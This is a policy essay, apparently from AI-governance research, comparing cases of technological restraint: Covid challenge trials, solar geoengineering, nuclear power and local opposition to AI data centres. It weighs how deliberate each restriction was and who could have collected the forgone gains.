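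The team wanted to find a safe dose and observe an infection from its first hour, which has to be done before such a trial can test a vaccine, so this one tested none. In a second British study, 36 people who already had antibodies received doses up to 10,000 times as large. *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection* reports that none of them developed a sustained infection. Once most people had some immunity, researchers could hardly infect anyone with the original strain. The method would therefore have been most useful in the first months of the pandemic, but nobody was ready to use it then.

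### What a month was worth

AI Impacts starts from an Institute for Progress estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion, including 1.1 to 1.4 million deaths. That is $0.4 trillion to $0.9 trillion a month over the 25 months from March 2020. AI Impacts assumes that a vaccine two months earlier would have removed two average months of pandemic, and multiplies by four to get a worldwide figure. It also considers a plan it calls very speculative, in which doctors save six months by exposing volunteers to a sick person in spring 2020 instead of to manufactured virus.

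| Effect of an earlier vaccine | Two months earlier | Six months earlier |
|---|---|---|
| US cost avoided | $0.8–1.8 trillion | $2.4–5.3 trillion |
| World cost avoided (four times as much) | $3.2–7.2 trillion | $9.6–21.2 trillion |
| US deaths avoided, using the monthly average | 90,000–110,000 | 260,000–340,000 |
| US deaths avoided, comparing the years before and after vaccination | 20,000 | 60,000 |

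The last two rows measure the same thing but differ by a factor of about five. Americans kept dying in large numbers after the vaccines arrived, partly because new variants spread and people took fewer precautions, so an earlier vaccine would not simply have cut the pandemic short. Doses were also scarce at first, which would have limited how many people authorisation two months earlier could help, though the first doses would have gone to those at greatest risk.

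Berry and colleagues published a more careful estimate in 2020, based on simulations of the epidemic in every state under several trial designs. If researchers could prepare a challenge trial in 30 days, it would bring a vaccine one month sooner than the best conventional design, preventing 1.1 million infections and 8,000 deaths in the United States. At $10 million a life, preventing the deaths alone would be worth $80 billion, a fifth or less of AI Impacts' monthly figure. The true value was probably higher, because the simulation leaves out lost work and schooling, and its data end in June 2020, before the deadly winter wave.

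The challenge trial's advantage depended on preparation taking only 30 days. When it took longer, the conventional design usually did better. In the simulation, a challenge trial led to a licence between March and June 2021, but the real vaccines arrived at least three months earlier. They were far more effective than the 50% that Berry and colleagues assumed, and the FDA used a faster emergency procedure.

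Advocates still think challenge trials could have saved months. Reason's *U.K. Approves Clinical Trial That Will Deliberately Expose Volunteers* argues that a challenge trial could have proved Moderna's vaccine effective in about six weeks and that the FDA could have authorised it before the end of September 2020. By then 212,000 Americans had died of COVID-19, and by the following February 502,000 had. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that puts the possible saving at one to eight months, and 720,000 years of life for each month saved.

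Opponents of challenge trials reply that waiting for infections was not the only source of delay. Growing a suitable virus takes months. Trials on young volunteers reveal little about how well a vaccine protects old people, whose immune systems respond less strongly. Gavi's *What are COVID-19 challenge trials and why do we need them?* adds that regulators need large numbers of people to judge safety, so no vaccine can win approval on a challenge trial alone. In September 2020 the FDA told companies not to apply for authorization until they had two months of safety data on at least half their participants. Under that rule, proving sooner that a vaccine worked would have saved little time.

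The FDA chose that rule, however, and Asterisk finds the reasoning hard to understand, because the rule applied whatever the size of the trial. Berry and colleagues thought that a safety study of 5,000 people could run while the agency reviewed the application. CEPI, an international vaccine foundation, estimates that getting from the start of the work to authorisation could have taken as little as 250 to 300 days. It took 326 days, so the possible saving was roughly one to two and a half months. A challenge trial could have contributed to that only if someone had started growing the virus in February or March 2020. The loss was more plausibly a few hundred billion dollars than several trillion, and much of it came from the safety rule and the slow start rather than from a refusal to infect volunteers.

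The companies could not have collected much of that value either. In late 2020 economists valued a course of vaccine at $5,800 to society, while manufacturers charged $6 to $40, less than 1% of that. AI Impacts thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions more in profit by arriving two months earlier, but Korzekwa doubts even this, since demand was not changing that quickly. But if a healthy 20-year-old had died in a trial, newspapers would have blamed the sponsor. Johnson & Johnson already faced blame for its part in the American opioid crisis, and NIH officials feared that a death would damage trust in vaccines generally.

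### Copying a volcano

In 1991 Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines blew millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the weather. The gas formed fine droplets that reflected a little sunlight back into space. The planet cooled by about 0.5°C for more than a year, according to *Start-up chce ochłodzić Ziemię* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Rain washes particles out of the lower air within days, but in the stratosphere they last a year or two.

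The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would copy this with aircraft that release reflective particles every year. AI Impacts puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, far less than it would cost to replace fossil fuels quickly. Side effects could include damage to the ozone layer, shifts in rainfall and a whiter sky. The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, which would keep building up and making the oceans more acidic.

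Stopping solar geoengineering would be dangerous while carbon dioxide levels remained high. If a war or a change of government grounded the aircraft after several decades, the particles would soon fall out and the warming they had masked would arrive within a few years. The Oxford physicist Raymond Pierrehumbert describes this as catastrophic and sudden warming in *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Capital. Future governments would have to keep the aircraft flying until carbon dioxide levels fell.

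AI Impacts reaches its estimate of trillions of dollars by assuming that the particles would prevent most of the damage that climate change would otherwise do by mid-century, which it puts at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year. It subtracts up to about $100 billion a year for weaker solar power and possibly smaller harvests. It does not put a dollar value on the danger of stopping, conflict between countries or unknown effects. It judges all the risks to be much smaller than those of unchecked warming, which Pierrehumbert is unlikely to accept.

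The estimate is for the middle of the century, when the planet will be warmer and the damage greater, so nobody has lost this money yet. Because the particles work within a year or so, a government that waits until 2050 can still get most of the gain from then on. Refusing now means accepting the smaller damage that occurs in the meantime and forgoing the research that would show whether the method is safe. Geoengineering is therefore a much weaker example of a society resisting a huge temptation than its place at the top of the list suggests.

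The gain is also hard for any one actor to collect:

| Who might do it | Net gain a year, by AI Impacts' estimates | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| All countries together | $1–10 trillion by mid-century | They must agree on how much to cool |
| One large country | About $10 billion | Too little research to trust the method |
| A coastal city | Less than from building levees | Levees cost the same or less |
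| An oil company | Marginal | Public anger and lost customers |

A government that acted alone would also get the blame. If the monsoon failed in India the year after China started spraying, nobody could quickly prove that the spraying hadn't caused it. Ten billion dollars would do little to make up for that. But one large country could still cool the whole planet without anybody's permission, even if most governments refused to take part. In this respect, geoengineering is more like AI than nuclear power is.

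### A taboo and a cancelled balloon

Green recounts in *A Fringe Climate Solution Moves Into the Mainstream* that scientists told the White House about the possibility of reflecting sunlight as early as 1965. Until 2006, researchers published only one or two papers a year on geoengineering. Many feared that governments and oil companies would use it as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the ozone layer, argued in a climate journal that the idea deserved serious study. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year.

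AI Impacts counts two attempts since 2010 to test solar geoengineering outdoors, and neither went ahead. The better known was Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). Its team wanted to send up a balloon, release at most a couple of kilograms of calcium carbonate (chalk) about 20 kilometres up, and fly back through the plume to measure how the particles spread and reacted with the air.

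Harvard's team planned to test the balloon in northern Sweden in June 2021 without releasing anything. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and environmental groups objected, and an advisory committee told Harvard to postpone the flight. Rzeczpospolita dates the cancellation to 2021, though Harvard only formally ended the project in 2024. The chalk could hardly have harmed anyone, but the opponents objected to what the research might lead to.

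Korzekwa points out that this reasoning is circular. Opponents reject experiments because nobody has shown that geoengineering is safe, but their opposition prevents the experiments that could show it. Mary Church, who campaigns against geoengineering at the Center for International Environmental Law, argues in *Recenti sviluppi della geoingegneria evidenziano i pericoli della normalizzazione* (2026) that only large-scale use over a long period could reveal its effects, so the test would have to involve the whole planet. She is right about rainfall, because a few kilograms of chalk are too little to affect it. But the experiment would still have shown whether the particles clump together or damage ozone, and researchers could have used those results to rule out a material.

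Hundreds of academics have signed a call for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, which would also end public funding for research on it, and African environment ministers have backed non-use. In April 2026 the EU's member governments asked for a moratorium on deployment. Yet research funding is growing. The British agency ARIA committed £57 million in 2025. In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day summit in Reykjavik, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) describes it as the field's hesitant first public gathering. *Behind closed doors, the politics of solar geoengineering are shifting* (Hiar, 2026) quotes a former UN official who says that American and European policymakers are considering the technology but will not yet say so publicly. Higher temperatures have raised the expected benefit of solar geoengineering,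 and opposition has started to weaken before any government has tried to deploy it.

### Two companies and three state bans

Private companies have gone ahead without waiting for scientists. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. After it launched balloons from Mexico, the Mexican government announced a ban in January 2023, and in 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities. *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026) reports that the company earned $10,328 in November 2026 and had $527,318 left, enough for 13 months. It is therefore losing about $40,000 a month and may run out of money before regulators stop it.

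Stardust Solutions, which three Israeli physicists founded in 2023, is more serious. It has raised $75 million, most of it in a round led by the venture capital firm Lowercarbon Capital, according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). It is developing particles of silica, a common food additive, to use instead of sulphur, and some of them have a chalk core. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, says that a million tonnes would cool the planet by about 0.5°C and that replacing the particles each year would cost about $10 billion. So far the company has run only laboratory tests, and its six technical papers have not yet been peer reviewed. David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, thinks that it greatly exaggerates how sure anyone can be that its particles are less risky than sulphur.

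Stardust wants to sell to governments. If they paid the full $10 billion a year, that would be 0.1 to 1% of the benefit that AI Impacts expects, and most of the money would go on particles and aircraft. The business would still be attractive, and unlike a utility or a vaccine maker, Stardust has nothing else to sell, so it has a strong incentive to lobby for deployment. In *Planetary Power*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, Olivia Lazard (2026) sees governments and companies increasingly pursuing solar geoengineering for strategic advantage, which a single country could gain for itself.

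Meanwhile, American politicians are trying to ban solar geoengineering. *The Case Against Blanket Bans* (University of Houston Law Center, 2026) counts 133 bills in 38 states since 2023 against solar geoengineering, weather modification or both. Tennessee enacted a ban in 2024, and Florida and Louisiana followed in 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, legislators in 29 states introduced 70 such bills in the 2026 sessions, but only one became law. That one was probably an amendment to Louisiana's existing ban.

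Many supporters of these bills believe that the white trails behind aircraft are chemicals sprayed in secret. The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 189* (2026), as amended, covers substances released "by the burning of fuel in an aircraft engine". Florida's law requires officials to respond when residents report such trails, according to SRM360, a news service on solar geoengineering. The bans are deliberate, but the states gave up almost nothing by passing them, because nobody was doing geoengineering there. The bans also cannot keep the particles out, because winds in the stratosphere would carry anything released over another state or country around the world.

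## Local opposition to AI data centres

Local opponents have defeated dozens of AI data centre projects, though most of these opponents want to protect their town rather than slow AI. Unlike the American states that banned geoengineering, they are trying to stop some of the world's richest companies in the middle of a building boom. In spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in total that year, by the Financial Times's count, most of it in data centres and the chips inside them.

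A data centre is a building full of computers. Data centres that train and run AI models need far more electricity than older ones, and a 500-megawatt site at full power uses about as much as 400,000 American homes.

### Why residents object

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, tracks opposition to data centres across the United States. Its report *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists the usual complaints as higher utility bills, water use, noise, falling property values and the loss of green space.

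A large data centre can raise its neighbours' electricity bills in two ways. On a grid with little spare capacity, power companies have to run costlier plants to meet the extra demand, which raises the wholesale price for every buyer. The utility may also need new lines and substations, and unless regulators charge the data centre for them, other customers share the cost. A Cornell study of four large American grids between 2020 and 2025 found that wholesale prices rose most where the grid was already stretched, and that poorer rural households bore a disproportionate share of the cost, according to CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

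Many data centres also evaporate water to cool their computers, which worries people in dry places such as south Texas. Closed-loop systems reuse water but usually need more electricity. The cooling fans run day and night, and a commission in Fort Worth recommended studying the low-frequency noise.

In August 2026, 75% of Americans told Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate publication Heatmap News, that they would oppose a data centre near their home. A year earlier they had been split roughly evenly, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). In its exit poll at the midterm elections on 3 November, CBS News found that large majorities of both Republicans and Democrats opposed local data centres. Most voters thought AI did more harm than good, and those voters opposed data centres, while people who expected AI to help society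 were more open to them. The poll can't show which opinion came first. Some people probably oppose data centres because they dislike AI, and others may have come to dislike AI because a company wanted to build a data centre near them.

### How towns refuse

A data centre developer may need a town to rezone farmland, a water authority to supply the site, a state agency to issue air permits and a utility to connect it to the grid. Opponents can contest each approval. A town that bans data centres permanently risks losing in court, because courts often treat a total ban on a lawful land use as illegal. The Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) explains that local governments have therefore turned to moratoria, which pause projects while officials write rules. Developers can challenge these too, for example by arguing that the council had no power to adopt one or did not give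 proper notice.

The pauses vary widely in length and in how much a place gives up by adopting one. Denton, Texas, adopted a 90-day pause in December 2026, and Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its own to June 2027. In Memphis, an 18-month pause failed on a 6–6 vote, and the council then passed a 135-day pause by 7 votes to 5. Boise temporarily banned "mega data centers" in November, although it had no applications for any (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). Independence County, Arkansas, also had no specific proposal when it adopted a moratorium that lasts through 2031 (Data Center Watch, 2026, *Briefing 09/24/2026*). Places without proposals give up little by pausing, at least for now. The board of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, had far more at stake when it voted in September to pause new applications.

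On 3 November, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on data centres, choosing tighter limits or requirements in 40 of them. Many measures set a cap of 25 megawatts, far below the size of a large AI site. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* points out that state law often protects projects that already have approval. The restrictions may even make existing data centres more valuable, since new competitors will find it harder to build. Some owners may therefore gain, just as established gas producers would have been richer without the shale boom.

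### Aurora, Saline and Caledonia

Vantage Data Centers wanted to build Trident, a 500-megawatt data centre, near homes on the edge of Aurora, Colorado. It would have been the largest announced in the state and could have received up to $39 million in city tax rebates. The city council rejected a six-month moratorium in August 2026 and an indefinite one in October. By then the mayor, Mike Coffman, had visited the site and concluded that the city's rules were inadequate. On 23 November he announced that Vantage had abandoned the project, and the council unanimously paused new applications until September 2027 or until it adopted new rules.

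The victory was incomplete. OUT FRONT Magazine's *Aurora Hits Pause on New Data Centers After Intense Resident Pushback* reports that, a few hours before the moratorium took effect, Microsoft applied to build a smaller data centre nearby. The council also left undeveloped land in the east of the city open to data centres. Nobody has shown whether Vantage will build Trident's capacity elsewhere.

In Saline Township, Michigan, the developer Related Digital wanted farmland for a data centre that OpenAI and Oracle would use. The township board refused to rezone the land in September 2025. Related and the landowners sued, arguing that the refusal illegally excluded a lawful use, and the township settled within weeks. A rural township could hardly afford a long legal fight over a project that Fortune (2026) puts at $16 billion. Opponents then asked the state's utility commission for a full hearing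 on the contracts to supply the site with power, but the commission approved them in December without one. Fortune reports that construction began weeks after the local vote against the project.

In October 2025 Microsoft withdrew a plan for a data centre in the village of Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, and said it would look for another site in the region. It was already building a much larger complex in neighbouring Mount Pleasant, and early in 2026 that village approved plans for more Microsoft buildings. This is probably the clearest of the three examples of construction moving elsewhere, though Microsoft might have expanded in Mount Pleasant anyway.

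### What the counts measure

Data Center Watch's total includes both projects that opponents have blocked and projects they have only delayed. Heatmap Pro counts projects that developers cancelled after sustained local opposition.

| Who counted | Period | What | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | To March 2025 | Blocked | Not given | $18 billion |
| Data Center Watch | To March 2025 | Delayed | Not given | $46 billion |
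| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January to March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April to June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Cancelled | 25 | Not given |
| Heatmap Pro | January to September 2026 | Cancelled | Not given | $260 billion |

The figures for early 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*, and those for the following quarter come from *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026). Only the first count separates delayed projects from blocked ones, and delayed projects made up more than two-thirds of its total value.

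Half of Heatmap's $260 billion is from July to September 2026. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reports an estimate of only $64 billion for the same three months. Heatmap thinks its own figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment, and the figure leaves out some projects that state moratoria have stalled. Heatmap found that developers cancelled about half of the projects that met local backlash in 2026. But they may have cancelled some for other reasons, such as a lack of power or customers, and Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* notes that more cancellations are to be expected when developers propose more projects. Both organisations sell their data to people who want to judge the risk of opposition.

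Heatmap's $260 billion in cancelled projects equals 36% of the $725 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026, but that percentage doesn't measure how much building opponents stopped. The $725 billion is one year's worldwide spending, and part of it pays for chips in existing buildings. The cancelled projects belonged to many developers, who would have spent the money over several years. Spread evenly over four years, the loss would be $65 billion a year, or about 9% of the four companies' planned spending. The loss would be smaller still if developers would have abandoned some of the projects anyway, or if anyone built replacements.

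### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered regulators to audit data centres before connecting them to the grid. Less than a year earlier he had called Texas the epicentre of AI. Requests to connect to the main grid had reached 474 gigawatts, more than five times its record demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centres.

*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) says that no data centre project may move forward until the audit is complete. Developers had to disclose their owners, tax breaks, expected use of power and water, and plans to limit noise and light. ERCOT, which runs the grid, stopped its first group study of large power users the same day. It also stopped giving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on.

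The order covered data centres of any type or size that were waiting for a grid connection, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). It probably did not cover projects in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, or sites that generate all their own power and don't connect to the grid. It did not shut down the 335 data centres that the Texas Tribune had found already operating. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle" and wanted a law instead, according to The Business Journal (2026).

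On 21 September Abbott added a second pause and told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres. This could also affect sites with their own gas turbines, since turbines need air permits. In October campaigners noticed that the agency was still clearing some construction permits. The agency suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system.

Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators passed stricter laws. Before the vote, Data Center Watch had found little evidence that a candidate's position on data centres reliably decides elections, and one result can't settle the question.

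The environmental agency had resumed issuing permits by 16 November, and soon approved an air permit for a $24 billion SpaceX data centre at Starbase, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign by 28 November that ERCOT had lifted the grid pause, although many people had concluded that the whole freeze was over. On 3 December KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reported that 95% of the projects had answered the audit, but only six of more than 400 had said they were willing to publish their answers. ERCOT's findings were due on 10 December, and the utility commission planned to discuss them a week later. Hinojosa takes office in January.

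The pause has helped filter the connection requests. In September ERCOT provisionally put 204 projects (66 gigawatts) in its top tier and excluded 373 others (302 gigawatts) from the first study. Thomas Gleeson, the utility commission's chairman, had already said that much of the requested demand would never come to Texas. Developers often ask for more connections than they need, so a pause on 1,800 requests holds back far fewer than 1,800 buildings.

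### Other states and Washington

In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, began a year-long pause on building the largest data centres, the first statewide moratorium of its kind. Legislators in 14 states had proposed moratoria by the end of March, and Data Center Watch says Maine fell one House vote short of adopting one. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that governors and legislators in other states were hesitant to follow New York, although at least one city or county in most states had moved to pause construction.

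Donald Trump criticised Hochul's decision and said that communities which oppose data centres "want to end up being backwards and poor". In an executive order of December 2025, he asked officials to draft a federal law overriding many state rules on AI. But the law was to leave state rules on data-centre infrastructure in place, apart from general permitting reforms, so the order gave developers no way around local zoning.

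### Whether the building stopped or moved

Companies have kept building despite the cancellations. Goldman Sachs expects US data centres' demand for power to rise from 31 gigawatts in 2025 to 66 in 2027, according to the Swedish business report *Motståndet mot datacenter växer* (Dagens PS). The projects that Heatmap counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, about an eighth of that increase. In October 2026 Heatmap reported that the largest technology companies would spend more than $800 billion on data centres and AI that year. They might have spent more without the opposition, but nobody has estimated how much.

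There is better evidence of delay, though local opposition is only one cause. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February 2026 that 30 to 50% of the capacity due to open that year would be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and local opposition among the reasons. Sightline did not separate their effects, which also interact. Opponents have more time to organise while a developer waits for a transformer, and a developer who loses a site may also lose its place in the queue for power. American banks now check local support more carefully before lending, so opposition can stop a project before it appears in any count.

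Some data centre construction has moved to sites with their own power. International Business Times UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* describes private gas turbines as a way around the grid pause. Turbines let a company avoid the wait for a grid connection, whereas the restarted reactors that some AI companies are relying on take years to return to service. But turbines don't remove the noise, and they add air pollution, which gives neighbours another reason to object. Companies wanted to avoid long grid queues even where nobody opposed their data centres, so the counts can't show how many chose gas because of opposition.

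It is even harder to tell whether opposition has pushed data centres abroad. OpenAI and its partners announced a huge campus in the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, before most of the American cancellations, and cheap energy and state money were enough reason to build there. Neither Data Center Watch nor Heatmap tracks where a cancelled project's money is spent next. A company that loses a site in Colorado can put the same chips in Texas or Abu Dhabi, where they would contribute about as much to AI development.

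## How far the restrictions were deliberate

Each town that refused a data centre made a decision, but nobody decided what their combined effect on AI should be. Several older technologies stalled in much the same way. For each of the seven technologies, the table shows whether anyone decided to stop it, what the gain was and who could have collected it, how good the substitutes were, whether other countries continued, and what happened when the gain grew. Nuclear power has two rows because Americans and Europeans restricted it differently.

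| Technology | Decision to stop | Forgone gain, and who could collect it | Substitutes | Other countries | When the gain grew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors in the US | None | Tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly cleaner air and lower bills; utilities could collect little | Coal, later cheap gas | France, South Korea and China kept building | Washington loosened the rules from 2024, but new plants take years |
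| Reactors in Germany and Italy | Laws and referendums | In Germany €3–8 billion a year, mostly lives; utilities could collect a small part | Coal and imported power | France kept its reactors | Germany waited a few months, then closed its last three; Italy lifted its ban in 2026 |
| Modified crops in the EU | Partly | €0.4–0.9 billion a year for farmers, plus a climate benefit; seed companies could collect a share | Conventional seed, pesticides, imported soy | Farmers in the Americas planted them widely | EU eased rules for feed imports and some edited plants |
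| Supersonic flight over US land | Written rule | At most a few billion dollars a year; airlines could collect most | Ordinary jets | A Soviet airline flew over land for seven months | FAA proposed allowing inaudible flights |
| Fracking in France, Germany, England and New York | Laws and ministers' or regulators' decisions | Unknown in Europe; companies and governments could collect most there | Imported gas | American companies fracked and exported | England lifted its ban for five weeks; the others kept theirs |
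| Covid vaccine challenge trials | None | Perhaps a few hundred billion dollars; manufacturers could collect about 1% | Ordinary trials | Britain infected volunteers but tested no vaccine | Companies and officials chose ordinary trials |
| Solar geoengineering | No general decision | Trillions of dollars a year by mid-century, on a disputed estimate; about $10 billion for one large country | Cutting emissions, at higher cost | No country uses it | Research money and political interest increased |
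| AI data centres in the US | Town by town, and some state pauses | No estimate; developers and AI companies could collect much of it | Another site | Building continues | Opposition grew along with investment |

### Who decided, and what they knew

The German phase-out, the Italian referendums, the supersonic rule and the French fracking ban were open decisions, with a public record of who made them and when. But deliberate restraint also requires that the body knew roughly what it was giving up, and few of these bodies did. The FAA made no estimate of what travellers would lose. French legislators banned fracking before anyone had drilled a test well, and Italians voted on three technical questions about payments and permits. The German parliament was better informed, after a decade of argument with the utilities, though many voters probably did not know how many people coal smoke kills.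 The best example of deliberate restraint is the Dutch government's decision in 2022 to keep the Groningen gas field at minimum output despite high prices, because the state could see the price of gas every day and would have received most of the money from extra production.

American reactors are at the opposite extreme, because officials added to their cost without meaning to stop them. Pielke found seven factors that help explain why a nuclear plant costs so much more to build than a gas plant. One is that the NRC charges its costs to the companies it licenses. He traces this to a policy of the 1950s, when officials regarded nuclear power as a private business that should pay its own way. The government was promoting reactors at the time. It paid for research and, through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, limited what owners would have to pay after an accident. The American Institute for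 Economic Research, a free-market group, wants to abolish this support along with the NRC, and in *Nuclear Power* (2026) it blames the industry's failure on technological complexity as well as government policy.

Europe's delays in approving genetically modified crops and Japan's nuclear shutdown were only partly deliberate. Both began with openly made decisions, then lasted for years because votes stalled in Europe and reactors were slow to restart in Japan.

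Governments have also tried and failed to make a general decision about geoengineering. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity agreed on a non-binding moratorium. At the UN Environment Assembly in 2024, Switzerland proposed a resolution on reflecting sunlight. According to the campaign site Geoengineering Monitor, African and other governments insisted that the resolution recognise the moratorium and call for an agreement not to use the technology. Switzerland withdrew the proposal, so the assembly neither endorsed nor forbade geoengineering.

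### Norms, accidents and regulators

Rick Korzekwa drew general lessons, some of which he calls very speculative, from the three case studies by AI Impacts on nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials. He gives most weight to social norms. He thinks that if Pfizer had infected volunteers in defiance of the FDA and medical ethics, it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived. A utility that ignored nuclear safety rules would face similar disgrace. People in these examples object to breaking the rules, whatever they think of the technology, so the norm strengthens bad rules as well as good ones.

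Norms can also outlast the beliefs behind them. Grace points out that people will defend a norm if they get into trouble for not defending it, even if only a few of them accept the reasons for it. This may be part of why restrictions with no obvious author are hard to remove.

Korzekwa also notes that opponents still cite the Tuskegee study and the Fukushima accident many years later. He suggests that memorable events may be useful to people who already oppose a technology, or that the events may have changed people's minds. Both could be true. The dates in Germany and Italy favour the second explanation. Merkel dropped her own policy within days of Fukushima, and Italians voted against reactors soon after each of two foreign accidents. Yet Chernobyl did not stop the French programme. German campaigners had been organising for a decade before Chernobyl and already had a party in parliament.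 A warning shot probably has the most effect where such an opposition already exists.

Regulators have their own reasons for caution. Korzekwa says the public blames them for approving something harmful but gives them little credit for approving something that goes well, and hardly anyone notices when they refuse something good. The effect is strongest for the ethics boards that review medical research. In the AI Impacts study of challenge trials, Heninger describes how researchers and their universities gain prestige from a discovery, while the board that approved the work seldom shares it. A board that approves a scandalous study becomes infamous, but it does not have to justify a refusal. The FDA also withstood political pressure to authorise a Covid vaccine before the 2020 election.

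Politicians can change this incentive. The telecoms publication Fierce Network reports that the Trump administration calls the NRC's approach "outdated and overly risk-averse" and says it keeps the country from building reactors for AI and other industries. The NRC is now blamed for refusing reactors as well as for approving them. Congress had already moved in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which only two senators voted against. The Washington Examiner's *Nuclear energy revival fueled by growing embrace by the Left* cites the vote as a sign of Democratic support for nuclear power.

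Korzekwa's last main lesson is that a rule limiting a technology's use also slows its improvement, because builders usually make a technology cheaper by producing more of it. The unimproved technology then attracts fewer buyers. For reactors, he relies on Lang's study, whose early cost figures other researchers dispute. He is unsure whether the same happened with challenge trials. In the AI Impacts study of geoengineering, Heninger argues that large countries hold back mainly because nobody has done outdoor experiments. He doubts that the usual worry about conflict between countries explains their restraint, since large countries often pursue their interests when international law is unclear.

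### Heninger's ratchet and Maas's unbuilt machines

A regulatory ratchet can develop without a plan, but in the AI Impacts study of nuclear power, Heninger leaves open whether the American one did. Regulators may have been given no reason to want new plants, or anti-nuclear activists may have intentionally used regulation to slow construction. Heninger says that finding out would require studying the motives of individual officials in the 1960s and 1970s.

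*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation breaks up such a cluster, it usually doesn't reappear in another country. Countries still build reactors to designs from before 1970. Even China's experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that ran in Tennessee from 1965 to 1969. American rules may have contributed to this reliance on old designs, but they never applied to Chinese engineers, who presumably had other reasons to choose proven ones.

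Heninger also writes that effective bans on frightening technologies result from "a concerted effort" and do not happen by default. This seems to conflict with the idea of a regulatory ratchet that nobody plans. Both can be true if campaigners work hard for particular rules while no one controls the total amount of regulation. In that case, advocates of a halt to AI cannot simply wait for a ratchet to start.

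Matthijs Maas argues in an essay for Verfassungsblog that people underestimate how often societies hold back, because they remember the weapons that countries built and forget most proposals that went nowhere. Edward Teller, who helped invent the hydrogen bomb, had plans for a 10-gigaton version, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Governments considered or began between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Historians may never learn of other projects that officials dropped without leaving records.

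Maas adds that people misread the cases they do know. They tend to assume that a government gave up a powerful technology only because it could never have worked. Sometimes they are right, but in other cases, he says, the reasons were infighting, treaty commitments, public pressure or real concern about risk. He also cites the mechanised sawmill, which English investors avoided for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed it. Since there was no ban, the case does not show that Parliament could have enforced one.

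According to Maas, countries found it easier to give up a technology on their own if it took a long time to develop, had an uncertain payoff and offered nothing profitable to sell along the way, or if a single institution controlled it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

### Who could have collected the gain

Korzekwa's own main doubt about the case studies is that he can't tell how tempted anyone was. The potential gains to society were very large, but he writes that the temptation facing any particular actor might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. If so, the cases are weak evidence of whether anyone would resist a trillion dollars.

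His doubt is justified for most rows of the table, because companies stood to earn so little that few people pushed against the restrictions. Several of the cases barely meet AI Impacts' own definition of a resisted temptation.

Korzekwa partly answers himself. Switching from coal to nuclear power could have saved Americans tens of billions of dollars a year, and some public agencies exist to produce benefits that no company could sell. Governments are willing to pay for such benefits, as they do when they subsidise solar panels and obesity research. But a minister gets little political reward for preventing deaths that voters do not attribute to coal, and may lose office after a nuclear accident.

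A government's temptation is easier to measure when it would receive the money itself. The Dutch state kept its promise and did not raise production at Groningen in 2022, which meant giving up roughly €12 billion. That is the best answer to Korzekwa's doubt, though the country found other gas in time. English ministers, who would have taxed any shale gas, dropped their ban almost as soon as prices rose. Airlines could have collected most of the gain from supersonic flight, but it was small. Data centres are the only case in the table where private companies expect to collect a very large gain. Their opponents have won at many sites, but total construction has kept growing.

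### Friction compared with choice

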